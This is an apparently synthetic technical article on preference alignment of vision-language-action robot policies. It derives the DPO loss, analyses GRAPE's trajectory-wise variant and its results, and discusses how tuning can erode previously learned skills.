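# Preference alignment of vision-language-action robot models and observed behavioural drift

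## Vision-language-action policies and the direct preference loss

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, and then train it on recordings of people operating robots so that it learns to imitate them. The result is a policy, which in robotics means any rule that maps observations to actions.

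Preference alignment adds comparisons to the training data. Each comparison pairs two ways of acting on the same task, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, and training makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. Since late 2024 roboticists have done this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss function developed for language models, and with variants of it. Tuned policies have often become better at their tasks, but some have also become less reliable or lost skills they had before. Such changes are called behavioural drift, which means a measured departure from demonstrated actions or from skills the policy had before tuning.

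### What a VLA takes in and puts out

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, identify three parts common to modern VLAs. A visual encoder turns each image into a list of vectors, a language-model backbone combines those vectors with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the backbone's output into robot commands. The decoder matters most for preference training because DPO needs the probability the policy assigns to a given action, which only some decoders provide.

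*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model that treats movement as text. It has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations. At each step it receives the instruction and one image, with no memory of earlier frames, and outputs seven numbers. Together they specify a small change in the pose of the end-effector, the tool or gripper at the end of the arm. A language model outputs symbols from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA's developers divided the range of each number into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a symbol, called an action token. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, because a few extreme movements would otherwise make the bins too wide. If that range spans 5.12 centimetres, for example, each bin is 0.2 millimetres wide. The vocabulary had only 100 spare slots, so the developers overwrote its 256 least-used tokens.

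The benefit for preference training is an exact probability. The model produces its seven tokens one after another, so the log-probability of an action $a$, given observation $o$ and instruction $q$, is a sum of seven terms that the network computes anyway:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,q)=\sum_{j=1}^{7}\log \pi_\theta\big(a^{(j)}\mid o,q,a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(j-1)}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $a^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th token. The policy is slow, producing about six actions a second on a consumer graphics card. The training signal is also somewhat crude, since the token loss treats a miss by one bin the same as a miss by a hundred.

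The other design outputs actions as continuous numbers instead of bins. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, takes two or three images, the instruction and the robot's current joint angles, and outputs the next 50 actions at once, as an action chunk. It is a flow-matching policy (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *π0*), which starts from random noise in the shape of a chunk and moves it in ten small steps to a plausible chunk. In training, the developers take a demonstrated chunk $A$, draw noise $\epsilon$, and mix them into $A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$ for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and is trained with a squared-error loss to predict the velocity $A-\epsilon$ that leads from noise to chunk. (The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, which does not fit its own integration rule.) The model has 3.3 billion parameters and can control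 a robot at up to 50 actions a second.

π0 outputs a velocity without a probability, so preference training on such policies relies on a surrogate likelihood, which researchers compute from the prediction error. This problem is common because the field has moved towards continuous actions. π0's successor, π0.5, keeps the flow-matching objective, and *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a later version of OpenVLA that replaces the token decoder with a small network that outputs continuous actions.

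### Copying demonstrations, and how small errors grow

Both designs learn first by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called behaviour cloning. The loss is the negative log-probability of what the demonstrator did, summed over a dataset $\mathcal D_{\text{demo}}$ of recorded steps:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{(o_t,a_t,q)\in\mathcal D_{\text{demo}}}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,q).$$

For a flow-matching policy, the squared velocity error replaces the log-probability. *OGPO* (2026) still describes SFT as a dominant way to adapt a pretrained VLA to a new task, so preference methods nearly always start from an SFT policy.

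SFT trains a policy on states the demonstrator visited, but the policy then runs on states it reaches by itself, where its errors can compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic statement of this problem. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's states (here $\epsilon$ is an error rate, not the noise above), it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. This is because the chance of at least one slip is at most about $T\epsilon$, and after a slip the robot may be in a state no demonstration covers, where it can keep erring for all the remaining steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, independent slips would average 0.1 mistakes per run, whereas the bound allows 10. In DAgger, the remedy the paper proposes, the learner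 acts, the expert gives the right action for the states the learner reached, and the learner is retrained on all the data gathered so far.

The worst case is more severe for continuous movements. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can have an execution error exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its training error, even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. The ways they list to avoid this include policies that depend on more than the current state, such as those that use action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that in suitably stable systems, fairly short chunks keep the error bounded however long the task runs.

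In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report that policies predicting one action at a time succeeded in 19.8 per cent of runs on ten long simulated household tasks, while policies predicting chunks of actions succeeded in 88.7 per cent. A policy that still decides at every step but uses an observation from several steps back reached 86.8 per cent, so the usual explanation, that chunks leave fewer decisions and so fewer chances for error, cannot be the main reason. They argue that an older observation has accumulated less error and so looks more like the training data. In their theory, the worst-case factor falls from $2^H$ for a task of $H$ steps to $(k+1)^{H/k}$ with a delay or chunk of $k$ steps. For $H=20$ and $k=10$, constants aside, it falls from about a million to 121. Delay does not explain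 the whole benefit, however. On a hard simulated task of assembling and hanging a tool, the delayed policy succeeded in 51.6 per cent of runs, against 75.2 per cent for chunked policies, which they attribute to chunked policies behaving like an average over many predictors.

Chunking slows the growth of errors but doesn't teach the robot what to do after one. Black and colleagues point out that a policy trained only on clean demonstrations rarely sees a mistake and has no example of recovering from one, so they mixed in broader, messier recordings. Even with this data, the SFT loss has no way to mark an action as bad. It treats a grasp that misses the cup by a centimetre and a swing that knocks it off the table merely as actions the demonstrator did not take. SFT therefore discards the many failures that robots produce.

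### Deriving the direct preference loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a way to train language models on preference pairs, where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a reply. For a robot, $x$ is the situation (observation and instruction) and $y$ is what the policy does in it, either a single action or a whole trajectory.

The starting point is an objective that was already standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Let $r(x,y)$ be a reward, a number that says how good $y$ is in situation $x$. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, usually the SFT model. The goal is a policy $\pi$ that earns high reward without straying far from the reference:

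$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

$\mathbb E$ denotes an average, here over situations from a dataset $\mathcal D$ and over the policy's behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the behaviour of $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily disagreement is penalised.

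This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the quantity to minimise becomes the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y).$$

Now define a new policy that takes the reference and multiplies each probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big).$$

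The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With these definitions, the quantity to minimise for each $x$ equals $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Knowing the optimum does not yet help anyone train a robot, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible $y$. For a single OpenVLA action that means $256^7$ terms, about 72 quadrillion. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

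$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\Big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is the scaled log-ratio of the tuned policy's probability to the reference policy's. Any policy paired with a reference policy defines an implicit reward.

The last ingredient is a model of where preference labels come from. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring $y_w$ (chosen) to $y_l$ (rejected) depends only on the difference between their rewards:

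$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a coin flip and a large gap gives near-certainty. Substitute the reward from the previous step, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two policies can compute. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, choose $\theta$ to make the observed labels as likely as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

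$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\sigma\big(m_i\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of preference pairs, and $m_i$ is the margin on the $i$-th pair, the chosen item's implicit reward minus the rejected item's:

$$m=\beta\,\Big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\Big)-\beta\,\Big(\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\Big).$$

The cancellation works only if both members of a pair share the same $x$. This is easy with chatbots, since one prompt can yield any number of replies. With a robot, the scene has to be reset to the same starting state. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a practical difficulty in applying DPO to robots.

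Training begins with $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$. Each gradient step then pushes up the log-probability of the chosen item and pushes down that of the rejected one. This push is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the current implicit reward, so pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that language models could degenerate when they removed this weighting. The loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, however wide the gap between chosen and rejected becomes. Because the loss depends only on this gap, the chosen action can itself lose probability while the gap widens, which is called likelihood displacement.

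The formula for $\pi^*$ shows the effect of $\beta$. If one action's reward exceeds another's by 1, $\pi^*$ multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the reference by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets modest preferences move the policy far from the reference, while a large $\beta$ keeps it close. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports from experience with language models that lowering $\beta$ generally helps until it gets too low, at which point the model assigns extreme probabilities to a few tokens and its output degenerates.

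### Why roboticists took it up

The alternative in 2024 was reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and receives a reward based on how well they work. Someone has to write that reward, and it is not obvious how to write a good one for folding a shirt. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also trains a critic, a second model that estimates how much reward to expect from each state. Most importantly, the policy has to keep acting during training, which on real hardware takes time and supervision and breaks objects. In *GRAPE*, an early application of preference alignment to VLAs, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) called reinforcement learning impractical for these models because online trajectories and explicit rewards are hard to obtain.

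DPO avoids most of this. It trains on a fixed file of pairs, much like SFT, and needs no critic. Xiao and colleagues count two models in memory, the policy and its reference, compared with four for the classic pipeline with a learned reward.

Some of DPO's appeal was overstated, or at least has dated. Within about six months of GRAPE, Liu and colleagues were tuning OpenVLA with PPO in simulation on a single graphics card. DPO needs no reward function in its loss, but something must still decide which behaviour is preferred in each pair. *NORA-1.5* (2025) builds its pairs from two automatic scores, one from a learned model that predicts whether an action leads towards the goal and one from the distance to the expert's action. These scores act as a reward, applied when the pairs are labelled rather than during training. The pairs are also fixed, and they come from states that some earlier policy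 visited. A tuned policy will visit others, which is the problem Ross and colleagues described for imitation. Researchers have continued to use preference post-training despite these problems, and *Logic-VLA* (2026) treats it as an established line of work, with versions for flow-matching policies as well.

### Test beds

Most of the evidence comes from a few shared benchmarks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced LIBERO (*LIBERO*, 2023) to study robots that learn one task after another. It has 130 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Three suites of ten tasks vary the spatial layout, the objects or the goal, and a fourth suite of 100 mixes all of these and includes the ten long tasks mentioned above. SimplerEnv, from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), copies two real set-ups, a Google robot and a WidowX arm, closely enough that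 simulated results correlate with real ones. Its tasks include picking up a Coke can, opening drawers and stacking blocks (*GIFT*, 2026). RoboMimic, from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), is useful because its demonstrators vary in skill. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) uses its recordings of six operators, who lift a cube, move a can and fit a square nut onto a peg.

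Researchers also test policies on real arms, such as the Galaxea A1 in the NORA-1.5 experiments. These trials are slow and sometimes risky. While validating SimplerEnv, operators stopped testing one policy on the drawer tasks after two attempts because they feared damage to the robot.

### Three measures of drift

Preference training is supposed to change the policy, so a departure from the reference is a problem only if the policy has moved away from behaviour it should have kept. There are three ways to check for this.

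**Likelihood of good actions.** Take demonstrations that played no part in the tuning, and compare how probable the two policies find the demonstrated actions:

$$\Delta_{\text{lik}}=\mathbb E_{(o,q,a)\sim\mathcal D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,q)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o,q)\big].$$

The average implicit reward of the demonstrated actions, divided by $\beta$, is negative when the tuned policy assigns those actions a lower average log-probability than the reference does. Computing it doesn't require a robot, though flow-matching policies need the surrogate likelihood. A negative value can be a false alarm. If the right token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its log-probability drops by 0.41, but a robot that always executes the most probable token moves exactly as before.

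The change in task success is the difference between the two policies' success rates on the same tasks, in percentage points. People care about this measure most, but it is noisy. With 50 independent runs per policy and a true success rate of 80 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be chance. The measure also ignores how the robot completes the task. A LIBERO run ends in success when the goal conditions hold, so a policy that knocks over a bottle on the way can score as well as one that does not.

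**Performance on earlier tasks or conditions.** A policy may improve on the tasks in its preference data while it gets worse at the rest, or under different lighting or camera angles. Xiao and colleagues discuss the language-model counterpart as the alignment tax. For robots, LIBERO offers a ready formula, negative backward transfer. Let $c_{i,k}$ be the success rate on task $k$ after the robot has learned the first $i$ tasks out of $K$. Then

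$$\text{NBT}_k=\frac{1}{K-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{K}\big(c_{k,k}-c_{i,k}\big),$$

the average loss on task $k$ as later tasks arrive. For a single round of preference tuning it reduces to the reference policy's success on the old tasks minus the tuned policy's.

LIBERO also shows that keeping this number down can make a network worse at learning new tasks. On the ten long tasks, one network had an average loss of 0.32 when trained with experience replay, which mixes stored old demonstrations into new training. With PackNet, which sets aside part of the network's weights for each task, the loss was 0.08, but the score for learning new tasks fell from 0.48 to 0.22.

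## Comparing whole trajectories: GRAPE

DPO does not specify what the two items in a preference pair should be. For a robot, the smallest option is a single action, but a single action is hard to judge because whether a two-millimetre move to the left is good depends on where the arm ends up. Success and failure are properties of whole runs, so in November 2024 Zhang and colleagues applied DPO to entire trajectories in GRAPE, using a loss they named trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO). They used it to tune OpenVLA and tested the result on a real arm and in two simulators.

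### The loss as a sum over steps

A trajectory $\zeta$ is the sequence of observations and actions from the first observation $o_1$ to the last action $a_T$. Its probability is the product of the probability of each action under the policy and the probability of each resulting response from the environment.

$$p_\pi(\zeta\mid q)=P(o_1)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid o_t,q)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(o_{t+1}\mid o_{\le t},a_{\le t})$$

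The $P$ factors depend on the physics of the scene and on nothing inside the policy. The tuned policy and the reference policy face the same table and the same carrot, so in the ratio of their trajectory probabilities every $P$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\zeta\mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\zeta\mid q)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,q)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid o_t,q).$$

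This is what makes the method practical, because nobody has to model how carrots roll. OpenVLA already computes each $\rho_t$ as a sum of seven token log-ratios. Putting the sums into the DPO loss gives TPO, with $\zeta_w$ the chosen trajectory of $T_w$ steps and $\zeta_l$ the rejected one of $T_l$ steps:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{(\zeta_w,\zeta_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\rho_t^{w}-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\rho_t^{l}\Big)\Big].$$

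As in any DPO pair, both trajectories must start from the same state with the same instruction. (The paper prints the partition function $Z$ as a function of the trajectory, but the derivation needs it to depend only on the starting state and the instruction.)

Zhang and colleagues describe this loss as equivalent to the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty. This is strictly true only where the same actions always have the same result, as in a deterministic simulator. The formula for the optimum raises the probability of every good trajectory, including those that were good by luck, but a policy can control only its actions. On a real table, the discrepancy probably matters little for a firm grasp and more for a cube that may or may not topple.

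The summed form is older than GRAPE. According to *SDPO* (2025), a method for language agents called ETO had already used the same sum to extend DPO to whole sessions, though without a rigorous proof. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) starts from a reward for each step instead of one for the whole trajectory. Each step then adds its own $\log Z$ term to the comparison, giving $T_w$ terms for one trajectory and $T_l$ for the other, which cancel only if the trajectories are equally long. The paper normalises by length to fix this. *SDPO* objects that the paper neither justified the normalisation nor discussed its effects. TPO avoids the problem by assuming a single reward per trajectory, but unequal lengths still affect it in another way.

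### From rollouts to pairs

Zhang and colleagues automated the ranking of trajectories, because ranking robot runs by hand is slow and needs expertise. The SFT policy first attempts each task five times. A vision-language model then splits the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a bowl and dropping it. Other vision models find key points in the image, such as the centre of the bowl, and GPT-4o writes short Python cost functions for each stage, based on the positions of the gripper and the key points.

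A cost counts only where it exceeds a tolerance. If stage $i$ has costs $c_{ij}$, tolerances $\tau_{ij}$ and importance weights $w_{ij}$, the stage cost and the trajectory's external reward are

$$C_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\max(0,\,c_{ij}-\tau_{ij}),\qquad R_{\text{ext}}(\zeta)=\prod_i e^{-C_i}.$$

Tightening the tolerance for collisions makes the same method favour safety, and tightening the tolerance for path length makes it favour speed. A product of exponentials is the exponential of the summed costs, so a given cost lowers the reward by the same factor whichever stage it arises in, although Zhang and colleagues say that the exponential form captures the dependence of later stages on earlier ones.

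The cost functions are also cruder than their descriptions. According to its comment, the third function in the paper's grape example checks that the grape rests in the bowl, but the code measures the distance from the gripper to the bowl. An empty gripper hovering over the bowl would therefore score well.

The full score catches such cases because it includes actual success:

$$R(\zeta)=\lambda_1\log\pi(\zeta\mid q)+\lambda_2R_{\text{ext}}(\zeta)+\lambda_3\,I_{\text{success}}(\zeta).$$

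Here $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. The first term, the self-reward, is the log-likelihood of the policy's actions under the policy itself. The weights are 0.01, 0.01 and 2, chosen so that the three terms contribute comparably.

In the formula as printed, $R_{\text{ext}}$ never exceeds 1, so after weighting it adds at most 0.01 to the score, while success adds 2. The self-reward is much larger in magnitude and depends heavily on the length of the run. If the policy gives each token a probability of about 0.6, a 29-step run contributes about −1.0 to the score and a 60-step run about −2.1, a gap of more than half the success bonus. The score therefore favours short runs and, among runs of similar length, those to which the policy already gave higher probability.

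For each task, the procedure pairs the $m$ highest-scoring trajectories with the $m$ lowest-scoring, which gives $m^2$ pairs. In the experiments $m$ was 1, so each task supplied its best and worst run out of five. The best run need not be a success. At the SFT policy's simulated success rate of 28 per cent on familiar tasks, five independent attempts all fail about 19 per cent of the time, and the chosen trajectory is then the highest-scoring failure. This lets the method learn from tasks the policy cannot yet do, but it also makes some failed behaviour more likely.

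GRAPE then trains the policy on the pairs for one pass, adjusting only small added weight matrices (a technique called LoRA), and uses the updated policy to collect new rollouts. This partly answers the objection that fixed preference pairs become outdated as the policy changes, since the new pairs contain mistakes the current policy makes.

The preference datasets were tiny. For the real arm, Zhang and colleagues ran each of 15 tasks five times and kept 30 of the 75 trajectories, which is consistent with pairing the best and worst runs of each task to make 15 pairs. The preceding SFT stage had used 320 demonstrations. The preference sets had 80 trajectories for SimplerEnv and 20 for LIBERO.

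### How length enters the margin

TPO pushes up the log-probability of every step in the chosen trajectory and pushes down that of every step in the rejected one, with the same strength at each step. A longer trajectory therefore has more influence on the margin. What follows is a deduction from the loss, not a finding of the GRAPE paper.

Suppose a successful trajectory has 60 steps and a failed one has 120, and training moves every step's log-ratio by 0.01 in the intended direction. The successful trajectory then adds $60\times0.01=0.6$ to the margin (before multiplying by $\beta$), and the failed one adds $120\times0.01=1.2$. Two thirds of the improvement comes from making the failed trajectory less likely, because it has twice as many steps.

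With the same numbers, suppose training lowers the log-probability of every recorded action by 0.01. The chosen trajectory's sum falls by 0.6 and the rejected one's by 1.2, so the margin grows by 0.6. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on this pair falls from 0.693 to 0.664, even though the successful run is 55 per cent as probable as before. Raising every log-probability by 0.01 would increase the loss. When failures are longer than successes, then, lowering the log-probability of every recorded action by the same amount reduces the TPO loss.

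A failed run can realistically be twice as long as a successful one. The SimplerEnv demonstrations behind GRAPE average 29 steps, while a failed run often continues until the time limit, which was 60 steps in a later study on the same simulator. The self-reward widens the length gap between chosen and rejected runs by making short runs more likely to be chosen. On the real arm, the average run shortened from 142 steps under SFT to 132 under GRAPE. A preference for short trajectories could explain this, but so could a higher success rate, since the robot stops sooner when it succeeds.

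The imbalance isn't necessarily harmful. Many of the extra steps in a failed run happen in situations a good run never reaches, such as an empty gripper circling above a plate, and training is meant to make those actions less likely. But the network uses the same weights in all situations, so making actions less likely in bad situations can also change the policy's behaviour in good ones. The loss also doesn't specify where the removed probability should go.

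One fix is to divide each sum by its number of steps. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives TPO in this form and attributes it to GRAPE, although the GRAPE paper uses the plain sum. With the division, a shift of 0.01 per step counts as 0.01 for either trajectory, whatever its length. However, a single step in a 60-step run then has twice the weight of one in a 120-step run, so the imbalance is now between steps instead of between trajectories.

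Researchers working on language models and software agents have met the same difficulty. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compares DPO with a modified loss by how the relative probability of rejected and chosen text varies with their lengths. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies agents that operate phone apps, reports that standard DPO becomes less effective when paired trajectories differ in length and structure. The problem came partly from padding the shorter trajectory with empty actions, which carry no preference but still enter the loss.

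### Results on the arm and in simulation

In real-world trials on a Franka arm, Zhang and colleagues compared GRAPE with the SFT policy it started from and with a version of OpenVLA tuned by step-wise DPO. The in-domain tests were four pick-and-place tasks. The other tests changed the background, the objects, the type of action, the wording of the instruction, or whether the instruction referred to left and right.

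| Success rate, per cent | SFT | Step-wise DPO | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm, in-domain | 45.0 | 50.0 | 67.5 |
| Real arm, changed conditions | 30.4 | 37.7 | 47.7 |
| Real arm, all tasks | 32.3 | 39.3 | 50.3 |
| SimplerEnv, in-domain | 28.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |
| SimplerEnv, changed conditions | 30.1 | 34.3 | 43.1 |
| SimplerEnv, all categories | 29.5 | 33.7 | 43.1 |

The paper gives two different counts of its real-world trials. The main text reports 280 trials on 28 tasks and an overall success rate of 52.3 per cent for GRAPE. The appendix describes ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and its task-by-task table lists all 30. The category averages in the appendix work out to 151 successes for GRAPE, 118 for step-wise DPO and 97 for SFT, which match the reported 50.3, 39.3 and 32.3 per cent if each model had 300 trials.

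GRAPE's lead of 11 percentage points over step-wise DPO, from 300 trials of each, has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. The in-domain lead is larger, at 17.5 points (27 successes against 20), but it is weaker evidence because each model had only 40 trials, which gives a standard error of about 11 points.

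Most of the "unseen" tasks in the new-action category were of kinds already in the training data. The category consists of three button presses, two knock-downs and two towel folds. The SFT data contained 50 button presses and 50 knock-downs, and the preference data included three button tasks and two knock-down tasks. According to the paper, the button tests were new in their background noise and distracting objects. Only towel folding was absent from both datasets, and GRAPE completed 5 of 20 attempts at it.

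In SimplerEnv, GRAPE outperformed SFT by 13.6 points. The gain was largest for reworded instructions, where success rose from 28 to 47 per cent, and smallest for new objects, where it rose from 32.7 to 40.7 per cent. Much of the improvement came from better grasping. On in-domain tasks, the share of runs with a successful grasp rose from 50.5 to 71 per cent.

On LIBERO, GRAPE's average gain over SFT was only 2.7 points. OpenVLA already scored 76.5 per cent there, according to the comparison in *GraSLA* (2026), whose own model reaches 99.3 per cent. *VLA-RL* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 4.5 points on the same four suites from training OpenVLA with PPO. GRAPE's gain came from a few trajectories and was modest even though the base model had plenty of room to improve.

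The abstract gives relative gains in success rate, which sound more impressive than the gains in percentage points: 51.79 per cent on in-domain tasks and 60.36 per cent on unseen ones (58.20 in another version of the abstract). The in-domain figure is the mean of a 50 per cent gain on the real arm, where success rose from 45 to 67.5 per cent (22.5 points), and a 53.6 per cent gain in simulation, where it rose from 28 to 43 per cent (15 points).

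The figure for unseen tasks is harder to trace. Averaging the relative gains over eight categories, with only one of the two real-arm visual tests included, gives 60.3 per cent, close enough to suggest that the reported figure was calculated in a similar way. Categories with low starting success rates weigh heavily in such an average. On instructions about left and right, for example, the arm went from 6 successes in 30 to 14, a relative gain of 133 per cent. Across all the changed conditions, the success rate rose by 17.3 percentage points on the real arm and 13.1 in simulation.

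### What produced the gain

GRAPE's ablation suggests that the choice of pairs mattered more than the loss the method is named after. Zhang and colleagues retrained the SimplerEnv policy with parts of the score removed, and also with no ranking, pairing a random success with a random failure.

| How the pairs were chosen | Average success, per cent |
|---|---|
| No preference training (SFT) | 29.54 |
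| Random success with random failure | 34.63 |
| Ranking without the success term | 34.36 |
| Ranking without the stage costs | 36.83 |
| Ranking without the self-reward | 38.56 |
| Full score | 43.11 |

TPO on random pairs gained 5.1 points over SFT. Ranking by the full score added 8.5 more, over three fifths of the total gain. TPO on random pairs was less than one point ahead of step-wise DPO, at 33.7 per cent. If the DPO baseline had pairs of similar quality, comparing whole trajectories contributed very little by itself, and GRAPE's advantage came from how it chose which trajectories to compare.

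Removing the stage costs lowered success by 6.3 points, which is puzzling because, with the printed weights, they could only change the ranking of rollouts that were nearly tied. The code may scale the stage-cost term differently from the formula. Some of the gap may also be variation between training runs, since the table has one figure per variant and no measure of spread.

Repeating the procedure helped less each time. Average success was 43.11 per cent after one round, 44.77 after two and 44.92 after three. The first round produced 13.6 of the 15.4 points gained in total, and the later increases are too small to distinguish from noise. On new objects, success was 40.67 per cent after both the first and third rounds. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute the flattening to convergence, but the procedure is also limited because it can only promote behaviour that appears among five attempts.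 Ranking cannot find a better way to stack a cube if the policy never tries it.

TPO also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a trajectory. If a robot reaches for a cube, grasps it, carries it across the table and then drops it, TPO labels the whole run as rejected and penalises the good reach as strongly as the bad release. Similar steps in the chosen trajectory partly offset this, but only where the two runs resemble each other. GRAPE computes a cost for every stage, which could be used to assign credit more precisely, but it combines these costs into a single score before training, and the loss uses only which trajectory was preferred.

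Xu and colleagues build on this criticism by comparing trajectories stage by stage, and only where the previous stage was completed. In their tests on SimplerEnv, this raised OpenVLA's success rate to 51.6 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for their implementation of GRAPE. *Temporal GRPO* (2026) addresses the same problem in online reinforcement learning by splitting each rollout into detectable stages, so that one final outcome no longer determines the credit for every action.

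### Signs of drift

GRAPE's averages rose in every category, but its results did not improve on every task. In SimplerEnv, success with the Coke can fell from 38 per cent under SFT to 32 under GRAPE, and success with a half-size spoon fell from 40 to 38. On the real arm with reworded instructions, the rate of successful grasps fell from 65 per cent under SFT to 55 under GRAPE, although the rate of completed tasks rose from 45 to 50. None of these drops is large enough to rule out chance. The simulated rates are all even percentages, which is consistent with 50 runs per task. If so, the drop on the Coke can is a difference of three runs.

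The experiments also do not cover the other two ways of detecting drift. Zhang and colleagues do not report the likelihood of the chosen trajectories before and after tuning, so the paper does not show whether likelihood displacement occurred. They did not retest the policy on skills from OpenVLA's original training that lay outside their own tasks. They also do not report the value of $\beta$. This matters more for TPO than for DPO on single actions, because a sum over a hundred steps produces much larger margins at the same $\beta$.

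A later retest suggests these gaps are worth filling. When Xu and colleagues applied GRAPE to preference pairs drawn from another model's rollouts, OpenVLA gained 2.2 points on SimplerEnv, but π0.5 lost 3.5.

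## Preferences from human interventions and automatically built pairs

GRAPE's pairs need several runs from the same starting state, which can rarely be recreated when a robot is at work. If the gripper knocks over a cup, someone can put it back only roughly where it stood. Pairs of single actions are harder still to collect, because a person would have to restore the exact state in which the robot chose the action, in the middle of a movement. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, call this problem irreversible interaction and consider GRAPE's paired trajectories infeasible in the real world. Zhang and colleagues collected theirs on a real arm, so that claim is too strong, but resetting the scene does get harder outside a laboratory.

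### Labelling actions from a takeover

Xia and colleagues labelled single actions as desirable or undesirable instead of using pairs. Their method, human-assisted action preference optimization (HAPO), takes these labels from moments when a person corrects the robot. A later version of the paper, *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*, calls the method APO. An operator watches the robot run an OpenVLA policy that has already had SFT on the task. When the policy has difficulty, the operator steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a six-axis joystick, and the task continues without rolling back to an earlier state.

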